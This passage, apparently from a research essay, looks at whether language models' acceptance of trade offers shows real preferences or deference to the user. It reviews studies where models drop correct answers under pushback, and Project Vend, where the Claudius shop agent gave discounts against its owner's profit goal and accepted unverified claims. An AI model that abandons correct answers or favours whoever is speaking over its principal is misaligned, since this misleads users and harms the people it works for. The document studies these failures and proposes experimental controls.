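Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared challenges of different strength, using three open models and four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B kept 45% of its right answers when the user wrote "Please reconsider your answer to the initial question" and 42% when the user declared the answer incorrect, so nearly all the loss came from being asked to answer again. Gemma 2 9B kept 78% after the request and 57% after the declaration, so being told it was wrong had an additional effect. There was no clear trend across all five wordings and all three models.

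The researchers also tested whether models hold more firmly to answers they are more confident in. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the share kept always rose with confidence, and −1 means that it always fell. When the researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer tokens, the correlation averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average was 0.59 when they instead estimated confidence from how often it repeated an answer. On one set of factual questions, Llama's correlation using token probabilities was −0.89, meaning that it tended to give up answers more often when it was more confident in them.

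Mirrored offers cancel a bias towards accepting only if it is equally strong in both directions. If a model deferred most when it had a strong reason to refuse, it would be more biased towards trading its favourite item away than towards getting it back, so its preferences would look weaker than they are.

### Disapproval and the suggested answer

A user who says "No, it's Paris" disapproves of the model's answer and supplies another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's next message.

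| The user's next message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer without criticism | 77 | 1 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer without criticism | 10 | 57 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 15 | 65 |

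Tran's conclusion that the model responds to the answer the user supplies, and hardly at all to disapproval, holds for correcting errors but not for deference in general. The model fixed 57 of its 81 wrong answers when the user calmly stated the right one, and only 12 when the user merely objected. But disapproval alone made it abandon 71 of its 119 right answers, almost as many as a wrong suggestion did. Disapproval seems to make the model give up its answer without pointing it to a better one.

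Adding criticism to a wrong suggestion cut the number of lost answers from 77 to 30. If the model were mainly trying to soothe an unhappy user, the criticism should have raised that number. Perhaps the model is more likely to compare the two answers after an open contradiction than after a calm statement. However, the critical messages came from five templates and differed in wording as well as tone, so the drop may have another cause.

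The same design can distinguish deference from good use of advice. Microsoft's Phi-4 adopted the right answer in 50 cases when the user supplied it along with criticism, but gave up only eight right answers for wrong ones. Its responses evidently depended on its existing information as well as the user's suggestion. Llama 3 8B was much less selective, adopting 48 right suggestions but giving up 56 right answers.

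A trade offer always names what the user wants to happen, so it resembles a suggested answer more than a bare objection. If Tran's results carried over to trades, a model like Qwen2.5-7B would accept friendly offers more often than pushy ones. That would be a problem for experimenters, because most of them would write a friendly offer if they wanted a neutral prompt.

### Why a swap is easier to concede than a fact

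Unlike abandoning a correct answer, swapping a mug for a pen isn't a mistake and doesn't require a model to say anything false. Training assistant models to be accurate discourages them from giving way on facts, but it's hard to see what in that training would discourage a harmless swap. Lichtenstein's student similarly accepted three losing trades but would not say that he preferred the other bet. So Gemini 3 Pro's firmness about mathematics is weak evidence that it would refuse to swap a mug for a pen.

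A model also has less to check when it is offered a swap. In Pal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o kept 99% of its correct answers to school mathematics problems after a challenge, but only 57% of its correct answers to short factual questions and 55% of those to graduate-level science questions. It can work through an arithmetic problem again and get the same result, but it can't recalculate a half-remembered date, and it probably can't recalculate a mild preference for mugs either.

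Prior commitment is another reason to expect more deference in trade offers than on questions of fact. In the experiments on facts, a model that gave way had to contradict its earlier answer, whereas accepting the first offer in a money pump contradicts nothing the model has said. An experimenter could make the two cases more alike by first asking which item the model prefers and then offering the other one.

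Respect for the user's knowledge should make a model less willing to accept a trade. An objection to an answer is some evidence that the answer is wrong. But a user who offers a pen for a mug presumably thinks the mug is worth more to them than the pen, and if that user knows a lot about mugs, the model has a reason to keep the mug. An offer is good evidence in favour of accepting only if the user is well informed and wants the model to benefit. A model trained to be an assistant may well act as if its user wants it to benefit, which would be a mistake in a market, where other people have their own interests.

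Models' bets can also contradict their stated beliefs. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and told them to bet according to their own estimates. A consistent model would bet on whichever side it considered more likely than the odds implied. No model did so more than 79% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o bet on the wrong side more than half the time, although it placed perfect bets on a coin toss. The sample prompt included a worked example of a bet on "yes", which the models might have copied. Even so, a model that defends its stated opinion against a user might accept a trade that contradicts that opinion.

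### A shopkeeper that could not refuse a discount

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 test of how a model behaves when people ask it for real goods and money. The AI company Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. Anthropic told it to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius and were keen to get it to misbehave.

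Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It had agreed with the people who wanted discounts and then with the employee who questioned them, as one would expect if it deferred to whoever was speaking.

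Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests immediately. This fits the discounts and giveaways well, but not some of the shop's other failures. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Saying yes would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Another customer pointed out that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge that held the same drink for free, and Claudius didn't change course. The sales at a loss also have a simpler explanation, which is that Claudius often quoted prices for the cubes without looking up what they cost.

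The second phase supports that simpler explanation. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools, including a display of what the shop had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Prices went up, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The check supplies missing information and can work even if the model is just as inclined to please people.

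Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price rather than part of it. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Routing requests through a manager who wasn't talking to the customer did not by itself remove the generosity.

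Staff could still take advantage of Claudius by making claims it didn't check. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After further renaming, it announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. This looks more like accepting what the speaker claimed to know than trying to do them a favour.

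Anthropic again suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of the problems, and compares the models to a friend who wants to be nice. This is a reasonable guess, but Project Vend can't confirm it, because the company changed the model, tools, instructions and management at overlapping times and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Stronger prompts reduced the discounts, but so did employees getting tired of asking for them. A model playing the role of a friendly shopkeeper would also have behaved much like one inclined to help.

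Claudius had instructions to make money for the business, so refusing discounts would have helped the owner. Instead, it favoured the people it was talking to. In a trade experiment, the user usually writes both the instructions and the offers, which makes this kind of conflict harder to see.

### Accepting the first proposal

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. If the order lacked even one required dish or amenity, the customer paid for it and got nothing of value. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

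An agent that buys from whoever makes the first offer may be deferring to the seller. Deference could explain this bias only if the agent's helpfulness shifts from the customer it works for to whoever is talking to it, as Claudius's seems to have done. An agent trying to help its customer would have a reason to wait and compare offers.

The agents may instead have stopped searching. When Bansal and colleagues varied the number of businesses on the list, most models contacted only a few, however long the list was. An agent that has written to two restaurants and received one acceptable proposal may buy without trying to please the restaurant. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and wrote to every business on the list. Its bias can't be explained by too few enquiries, though it could still have bought before most replies arrived.

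Increasing the list from three businesses to a hundred also reduced the total benefit to customers, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with long lists contact more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest proposals they receive are more likely to be bad, and the agents accept them anyway.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by waiting until all the proposals have arrived and then showing them together in random order. If the agent picks the best one, it had been stopping too early, and if it picks the top one, it has a position bias. To test for deference, the experimenter could send a single proposal that lacks something the customer needs. An agent that only avoids searching has no reason to buy it, since an unsuitable meal is worth nothing to the customer.

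### Agents told to be disagreeable

If a model's acceptances depend on the role it is playing, changing the role should change them. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over consumer products, one as the buyer and one as the seller. An agent could name a price, accept the other side's offer or end the negotiation. The instructions described both agents with adjectives such as "very uncooperative", "very selfish" and "very distrustful" in some runs, and with the opposite adjectives in others.

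GPT-4o reached a deal in 37 of 100 runs with no personality prompt, 71 with agreeable adjectives in its instructions, and 1 with disagreeable ones. The agreeable adjectives raised the log-odds of a deal by about 1.4, and the disagreeable ones lowered them by about 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 never reached a deal when given disagreeable adjectives. The products and rules were the same throughout, so these differences came from the adjectives.

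The disagreeable agents moved away from their opening prices and exchanged counteroffers at nearly the usual rate, but hardly ever accepted one. GPT-4o's negotiations lasted 3.3 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 without the adjectives. As a control, the researchers told agents to keep making proposals but never to close a deal. These agents behaved differently from the disagreeable ones, whose behaviour also varied between models. The researchers therefore argue that the adjectives did more than forbid agreement.

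The size of the effect is uncertain. Both agents had the same personality, so a disagreeable buyer also faced a disagreeable seller, who may have made worse offers. An agent told to be "very uncooperative" could reasonably conclude that it shouldn't agree to things. The researchers found that the negative tone of the adjectives inflated the effect in their open-ended tasks, and that how much of it remained with more neutral wording depended on the model.

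Without any personality prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a deal in fewer than half of its negotiations (Keluskar and colleagues give both 31% and 40%). Grok 3 never reached one under any instructions. A model that said yes to everyone would have agreed almost every time. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models that ran the generous office shop. The models may be adapting to the setting, since a negotiation calls for holding out and an office shop calls for friendliness, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

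An agreement rate close to 100% would not prove deference. If a buyer would pay up to $12 for a lamp and the seller would sell it for as little as $5, any price in between leaves both better off, and two selfish traders should reach a deal nearly every time. Deference is visible only when the model accepts a price beyond its own limit, such as $14 as the buyer or $3 as the seller. The experimenter therefore has to know what the deal is worth to the model before counting its acceptance as a concession.

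## Whether pleasing the user is itself a preference

A buyer who pays $14 for a lamp worth $12 to them seems to have made a concession. But if the buyer also values the seller's happiness at three dollars, the price was a good one. The same thought leads to an objection against treating deference as a distortion in trade experiments:

1. An agent's preferences are whatever its choices reveal.
2. An assistant model reliably chooses what pleases the user.
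3. So it prefers pleasing the user.
4. So when it pays imaginary dollars to please the user, it makes no mistake by its own lights.

The first premise goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed inferring preferences from what people buy. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) explains that he did this because economists can seldom measure utility objectively.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and it's doubtful that it holds in general. Claudius, the model that ran Anthropic's office shop, gave goods away but didn't take up a customer's offer to overpay for soft drinks. Anthropic's welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), gives some support to a weaker version. It found that Claude preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions in several kinds of experiment. But a preference for helpful work isn't a preference for agreeing,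 since a helpful adviser often disagrees.

### How a pleased user removes the cycle

Suppose the second premise holds for some model. The model has no preference among items A, B and C, and each swap costs a dollar. If an outcome consists only of an item and the money spent, the model's three acceptances look like a preference cycle. Now suppose that an outcome also includes the user's reaction, and that every accepted offer pleases the user, which is worth $1.50 to the model.

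| The model holds | Money spent | Times the user was pleased | Total value to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before any trade | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| B | $1 | 1 | $0.50 |
| C | $2 | 2 | $1.00 |
| A again | $3 | 3 | $1.50 |

Each trade makes the model fifty cents better off. The last row is a different outcome from the first, so there is no cycle.

The acceptance formula allows the same move. Dividing the bias a by the sensitivity b converts it to dollars:

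b(u(Y) − u(X) − c) + a = b(u(Y) − u(X) − c + a/b).

An agent with acceptance bias a and sensitivity b to a trade's dollar value can also be described as an unbiased agent with the same sensitivity that gets a/b dollars of extra value from every acceptance. The eager agent had a = 2 and b = 1, so it may have a bias of 2, or it may value a pleased user at two dollars. Because the acceptance rates are identical either way, more trades of the same kind would not help to decide between these explanations.

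The loss can still be a mistake even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the model cares only about whether the user is pleased at the end, which is worth $1.50 in total, and that any refusal displeases the user and ends the series. A model that looks one step ahead still accepts all three offers, because each time it pays a dollar to avoid losing $1.50 of value. It ends up with A, three dollars less and a pleased user, for a net value of −$1.50. Refusing the first offer would have left it at zero. Its preferences are transitive, but if it knew which offers were coming, it made a mistake by its own standards. The fourth step of the objection therefore needs a further assumption, that each acceptance pleases the user again.

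### What choices alone leave open

The first premise has a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair: a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A model that accepts every trade could therefore be any of the following:

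- an agent that wants to accept and does what it most wants
- an agent that wants nothing in particular and accepts regardless
- an agent that wants to refuse and always does what it least wants.

The last of these is absurd, but all three behave identically in every situation, so observing the model for longer can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because pairs like these are among the simplest. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to describe them. To infer what an agent wants from its choices, an observer has to assume something about how it chooses.

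A defender of the premise can reply that there is nothing to discover, because a preference is just a pattern of choice. That definition makes the objection irrefutable but pointless. If an agent prefers whatever it chooses, none of its choices can be a mistake by its own standards, so saying that this particular choice wasn't a mistake doesn't defend it.

How an agent chooses also affects what it will do when its options change. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a diner whose rule is to order the second most expensive wine. A preference for that particular wine would lead to the same choice, but the causal model of the behaviour would be different. If the restaurant adds a more expensive wine, a diner who follows the rule switches, while one who likes the original wine keeps ordering it.

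The objection may also confuse what causes a preference with what the preference is for. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome, 1993) identifies this error in welfare economics. Human approval during training may have caused an assistant model's readiness to accept offers, and a user's enthusiasm may trigger it, without the model valuing either. Similarly, people who learned good manners from strict parents don't necessarily want to please their parents every time they say "thank you".

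### When two outcomes count as different

The redescription in the example split "holding A" into two outcomes. Philosophers have long worried about where such splitting should stop. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs an argument from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* about a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would look cowardly.

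Maurice can escape the charge of cyclic preferences by distinguishing "staying at home when I could have gone to Rome" from "staying at home when I could have gone mountaineering". The first is his favourite outcome and the second is his least favourite. Broome worries that everyone can do this. If any difference between two situations makes them different outcomes, no pattern of choices can violate the requirement of transitivity.

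Broome suggests two possible limits on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people draw any distinctions they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference gives a reason for a preference. Gustafsson adopts a rule close to the first. He applies it to an agent that tries to avoid a money pump by treating "A minus the fee, when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome. He thinks it's irrational to care about that difference, so the rule doesn't let the agent count the outcome as separate.

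Broome's limits rule out some excuses for a model that accepts every offer. It's hard to see why anyone should care whether the word that completed a trade was "yes" or "no", so a yes-no bias doesn't qualify as a preference. But it's reasonable to care about pleasing another person, and both limits would allow that preference. Because the limits concern only which preferences would be reasonable, they can't show whether an assistant model has this one.

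The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* mentions an empirical limit on how outcomes can be described, which seems better suited to models. On this approach, the right description of an agent's outcomes is the one that best balances fit and simplicity across all its preferences. "The user is pleased" therefore belongs in the description only if it also explains behaviour outside the trades that suggested it.

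### Making the supposed preference predict something

Dreier, in a 1996 proposal that Mamou discusses, would test Maurice's excuse by asking whether he would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. If so, he really cares what he turned down. Nobody can offer him that choice, because turning down Rome and turning down mountaineering happen on different occasions. The test is easier with a language model, because the user's wishes are a line in the prompt and an experimenter can offer the same trade with different wishes.

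A model that wants to please the user should change its answer when the user's wishes are reversed. A model that accepts the trade whether the user hopes for a yes, hopes for a no or will never read the answer has a habit of accepting, and a preference for pleasing the user doesn't explain it.

The preference should also have a reasonably stable dollar value. The model in the example values a pleased user at $1.50, so it should pay one dollar for an otherwise pointless swap, but not two. It should also pay about the same to please the user in another way, such as by doing the chore the user would rather not do.

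One can build a money pump even against a model's supposed preference for pleasing the user. The user says at the start that they will be unhappy if any of the ten dollars is gone at the end, then cheerfully proposes three swaps at a dollar each. A model that accepts all three ends up with an unhappy user. If its preference is to please the user, it has made a mistake by that standard, unless it reasonably took the later offers as a change of mind.

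Failing such a test doesn't prove that the model had no reason for its choices. Mamou imagines a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would fail a test designed for Maurice's fear of looking cowardly. Likewise, a model that ignores the user's wishes might care about something the experimenter hasn't thought of. But anyone who proposes another preference has to say what it predicts.

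### Do measured preferences predict later behaviour?

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute applied this kind of test to a different preference. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and separately to rank 36 of them. The two methods gave very similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested in new conversations whether these preferences predicted the models' behavior, without telling the models to act on them.

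| Behaviour in separate conversations | Relation to the measured preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five |
| Accuracy on reading questions, where right answers earn a donation | Slightly higher for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
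| Success at longer tasks using tools | No detectable relation |

The advice result is weaker than its correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more convincing, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Still, Slama and colleagues think the results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the deliberate pursuit of goals.

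On the reading questions, the effect was tiny even where it existed. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may push models to do well whoever benefits, and so outweigh their other preferences. A model that already tries its best for everyone can only show a preference by trying less hard for some. The tool-using tasks involved only ten recipients per model, too few to detect a small effect.

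If helpfulness outweighs other preferences when a user needs something done, it could also outweigh them when a user proposes a swap. A model might then have a real and stable preference for the mug and still trade it away. The study can't confirm this because it did not vary how much the models wanted to help. It also did not measure a preference for pleasing the user, but the same design could do so by estimating how much a model will give up to please the user in one set of conversations and testing whether that estimate predicts its behaviour in another.

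Asking the model why it accepted would be quicker, but the answer may be unreliable. When models refused to answer the reading questions, they sometimes objected that answering would be cheating, even where the pattern of refusals suggested dislike of the recipient.

### Three uses for the same trades

Whether deference counts as a preference matters more for some purposes than for others. If a researcher wants to know whether a model would rather have the mug or the pen, deference is a confound even if it's a genuine preference, because a wish to please the user is separate from how much the model values either item. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a framework by Dietrich and List that makes this precise by separating the properties of an option itself from those it has only in a particular context, and from properties of the context. The mug's size is a property of the mug itself, while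 being "the swap the user hopes for" is a property an option has only in that conversation. This researcher should use mirrored offers to remove the bias.

A researcher who asks whether the model's conduct as a whole is coherent has to include deference, because it's part of that conduct. Philosophers who define desires by behavioural dispositions take a similar view. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they have to check whether a language agent's total set of dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. A model that always pays up to $1.50 to please a user, however the user asks, could meet that standard. It's harder to argue that a model meets it if it pays $1.50 for a friendly request and nothing for a curt one, when both users would be equally pleased.

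A company that plans to let a model handle its money has a more practical concern, which is whether a stranger could take that money. If the model gives money away out of deference, the company loses the same amount whether the model wanted to please the stranger or merely had a habit of saying yes. Correcting for the bias would remove the information the company needs. Ranking the eager and the reluctant agent by money lost was misleading about whose preferences were cyclic, but it does show which agent the company shouldn't employ.

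Most trade experiments are poorly suited to the company's question because the same user gives the model ten dollars and then asks for it back a dollar at a time. Returning money to the person who supplied it harms no one. A prompt that measures exploitability needs a principal who owns the money and a separate trader who wants it.

### What a model can own or lose

A mug given to a model in an ordinary chat is gone once the conversation ends, so the model can't use it later as a person could. Some systems come closer to owning things. *AI Wellbeing* describes language agents that consult a written memory when deciding what to do, including one whose starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent could use a party decoration recorded in its memory in later plans, and giving the decoration away would change what the agent could do.

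Gustafsson only requires that a money pump leave the agent with something certainly worse in some respect it cares about and the same in all others, so the loss need not be money. It is hard to find such a respect for a language model. Mentioning money in a prompt clearly changes what some models write, but that's weak evidence that they care about it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, rated its own motivation before a task at 81.0 on average with no incentive, 85.0 with a prompt about money and 89.2 with one about losing money. But its performance score fell slightly with the prompt about money, from 5.11 to 5.01, and did not clearly change with the prompt about losing money, though the answers became about 4% longer.

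The model may have written what a motivated person would write. *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes a design that varies whether the prompt offers money and whether it gives the model a human persona or a standard one. If an offer of money affects only the models with a human persona, the money matters to the character and not to the assistant. A trade experiment could use the same four combinations to test whether any reluctance to lose the dollar belongs to the character, the assistant, or neither.

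An experimenter can also give the dollars a use, so that wasting them is a loss whether or not the model has a preference for money. Suppose an agent has a research task and must pay for each web search from the same ten dollars that it spends on swaps. If it pays for three pointless swaps and then can't afford a search it needs, it fails the task, and the user who set the task won't be pleased.

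## Offer designs that separate preference from compliance

A typical trade offer combines several influences. Here is one, which like all the sample wordings in this section is an illustration and not a tested prompt:

> You have a mug and ten dollars. I'd love to give you this pen for your mug and fifty cents. Do you accept, yes or no?

In these offers, the user obviously wants the swap, "yes" completes it and comes before "no", and the consequences of refusing are left unstated. An experimenter can change each of these features separately. Adding conditions takes less effort with language models than with people, because each one only requires some more short conversations. But a change that removes one bias can easily introduce another.

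### Changing how the model answers

The experimenter can replace the request for acceptance with a choice between two outcomes. Illustration:

> You have a mug and ten dollars. Do you keep the mug, or take the pen and pay fifty cents?

The items, the fee and the starting position stay the same, but the model has no proposal to agree with and no question to answer with "yes". If it takes the pen, a bias towards agreeing or towards the word "yes" can't be the reason. However, the experimenter no longer learns how the model responds to offers, so a study of exploitability also needs the original wording.

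This wording fails if "keep" makes keeping sound like the sensible thing to do. A version for a model that starts with neither item can test for that, much as the choosers did in Kahneman and colleagues' mug experiments. Illustration:

> You will receive either a mug and ten dollars, or a pen and nine dollars fifty. Which do you choose?

The final outcomes are the same as in the keep-or-take question. If the model picks the mug more often when it starts with one, the difference comes from the starting position or from the words that describe it.

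Listing the options can also change a model's answer. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models play standard economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. When they replaced open answers with a list of options, the models' choices changed significantly in about half the games.

Mirrored offers differ only in which item the model starts with, so comparing them cancels any constant acceptance bias. They double the number of trials and can't identify where the bias comes from. The method fails if the offers differ in anything else, as "this elegant pen for your mug" and "this mug for your pen" do by praising the pen only once, so the experimenter should generate both from one template.

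Each offer also needs its own conversation, because a model that has already traded the mug away in the same conversation may refuse to trade it back just to seem consistent. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that asking 25 budget questions in a single prompt, instead of one after another, made two small models less consistent, though it did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

Varying the question's wording and the order of the answers balances out a model's tendency to favor a particular word or position. The experimenter asks "Do you accept?" in half of the trials and "Do you refuse?" in the other half, and prints "yes or no" as often as "no or yes". Combining the two wordings with the two orders gives four versions of every offer, all with the same terms.

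Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show what can go wrong without this balance. They repeated an experiment in which Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, chose whom a self-driving car should spare in 50,000 pairs of accidents. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

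The original experiment also distributed characteristics such as age unevenly between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a preference about age. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several of the characteristics. A trade experiment could easily repeat this fault. If the mug is always option A, a model's preference for the letter A will look like a preference for mugs.

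Balancing can still hide a bias when two effects cancel, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Luna in Huang's experiment. Replacing the words with letters can expose this, but the letters may introduce their own bias, as with Llama 2. Researchers can also let the model answer freely and have a second model record the decision. When Huang did this, recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. This method requires a second request for each answer, and some answers will not contain a decision.

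### Making a refusal free

A model may accept because it expects a refusal to annoy the user or end the task. An explicit right to decline leaves the trade unchanged and removes that expectation. Illustration:

> You may decline. If you do, you keep the mug and all ten dollars, and we go on to the next question.

If the offer says that the conversation will continue after a refusal, the experimenter must continue it. The usual money pump stops at the first refusal, which gives a model that prefers to keep the conversation going a reason not to decline.

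This control adds almost nothing to the cost of the experiment, but it can overcorrect. If the prompt mentions only the right to decline, the model may infer that the experimenter hopes it will decline. "You may accept or decline, and either answer is fine" is more balanced. If the two wordings produce different acceptance rates, the model is partly treating the reassurance as a hint about which answer to give.

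The model should also be able to express indifference. Illustration:

> If you don't mind which one you have, say so, and a coin toss will decide.

A model trained to avoid taking sides may overuse this answer, however, and the experimenter would then learn little about mild preferences.

Replies that refuse the whole exercise need to be treated separately from replies that decline the trade on its merits. Wang, Yao and colleagues quote a model that said it "cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment". If the experimenter discards such replies, the acceptance rate covers only the conversations in which the model agreed to take part. Only four of the twelve published experiments the researchers reviewed gave the share of invalid answers.

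### Changing who makes the offer

Three sources for the same swap might read as follows. Illustrations:

- User: "I'd love to have your mug. Would you take this pen for it, plus fifty cents from you?"
- Rival trader: "A trader who is trying to make a profit offers a pen for your mug and fifty cents."
- Price list: "Posted rates at the exchange counter: one mug and fifty cents buys one pen."

The items and the fee are the same whether the offer comes from the user, a price list or a trader. With the price list, no person is expressing a wish or opinion, and with the trader, the model has no reason to think that the other side means well. If the model accepts the offer less often from the price list than from the user, it was probably responding to the user.

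The trader is the hardest of the three to interpret, because an offer made for profit suggests that the mug is worth more than the pen. A drop in acceptance may therefore reflect good reasoning about the trader's motives rather than less deference. The experimenter can reduce this problem by telling the model that the trader makes the same offer to everyone and has never seen the mug. The price list is weaker in a different way, because a user still wrote the prompt and the model may guess that this user wants to see trades.

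The user's version also contains an extra sentence, and any extra sentence can change an answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. After a model has given a moral verdict, the user either puts pressure on it, makes a remark with no opinion in it ("I have been looking at this particular question again this evening"), or adds nothing. The neutral remark separates the effect of the pressure from the effect of the user saying more. In a trade experiment, the user could remark that they bought the pen on a Tuesday. Adding this condition to the three offerers increases the number of trials by a third.

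### Fixing the role

A fixed role prevents apparent cycles that arise only because the model plays different characters in different trials. Illustration:

> You are choosing items for your own desk. Nobody else will use them.

The role is easy to add, but it limits the conclusion to how the model behaves in that role. Roles may also affect how consistent the model is, though the evidence conflicts. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that giving models specialist roles such as "economist" made their purchases substantially less consistent. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried fourteen personas, including several occupations, and found no significant effect on the consistency of any model's budget choices, though occupations did change the models' preferences in the games. Running a smaller set of trials with no role is a sensible precaution.

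The wording of a role needs as much care as the wording of an offer. Keluskar and colleagues replaced their hostile adjectives with a milder description of an agent that is direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o then reached a deal in 16% of negotiations, compared with its usual 37%, even though the new description sounds favourable.

### Offers with a known right answer

The next controls use offers that have an obvious answer, so that the experimenter can recognise a mistake. The simplest are null trades and plainly worse offers. Illustrations:

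- "You have a new blue mug. You can swap it for an identical new blue mug for fifty cents."
- "You have a new blue mug. You can swap it for the same mug with a broken handle."

Some trials offer the model a broken mug in exchange for a new one, using the same scene and style of offer as the ordinary trials. These offers measure how strongly other influences affect the answer when the items give no reason to accept, though they don't remove those influences. A model that accepts the broken mug is either ignoring the items or has a very large acceptance bias. The reverse offer, a new mug for a broken one at no charge, is just as useful, because a model that refuses it is probably refusing everything.

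A few dozen trials of each kind are enough. The trials look strange, though, and a model may assume that the user has an unstated reason for wanting this particular mug. A plainly worse offer also detects only strong biases, because a model that refuses the broken mug may still accept a slightly worse pen to please the user.

Induced value solves this by giving every item a payoff. Illustration:

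> Your score at the end is your remaining cash plus $3 for a mug or $5 for a pen.

If the payoffs make the pen worth $2 more than the mug and each trade carries a fifty-cent fee, trading the mug for the pen raises the score by $1.50 and trading back lowers it by $2.50. Because the payoffs set each item's value, the experimenter doesn't have to guess which item the model prefers, and the model has no reason to defer to anyone else's opinion of the items. If the model accepts losing trades more often when an eager user proposes them than when they appear in a price list, the user's wish probably explains the difference. The experimenter can also vary the payoffs to find the loss at which the model refuses half the time.

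The drawback of this control is that it replaces the preferences the experiment was meant to measure. A model with perfect scores on induced-value trades might still have cyclic preferences among real mugs, pens and books. It may also treat the payoff rule as an arithmetic exercise and answer more carefully than it would in an ordinary conversation, so the experiment would understate its deference. Or it may not pursue a high score, since the score can't be exchanged for anything. Researchers can check that the model understands the rule by asking it, in a separate conversation, for the score of each possible answer, but this doesn't show whether it tries to maximize the score when trading.

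The last comparison in this group is an instruction never to accept. Illustration:

> Discuss each offer as you normally would, but never accept one.

Researchers can present the same offers with an instruction to refuse every one, which shows what the model's refusals look like when it is following a rule. The model may also refuse nearly everything without that instruction. If it refuses to trade a broken mug for a new one as readily as it refuses the reverse, and gives the same kind of reason each time, its refusals resemble rule-following more than a judgement about the items. For a model that accepts too much, researchers can make the same comparison using an instruction to accept every offer.

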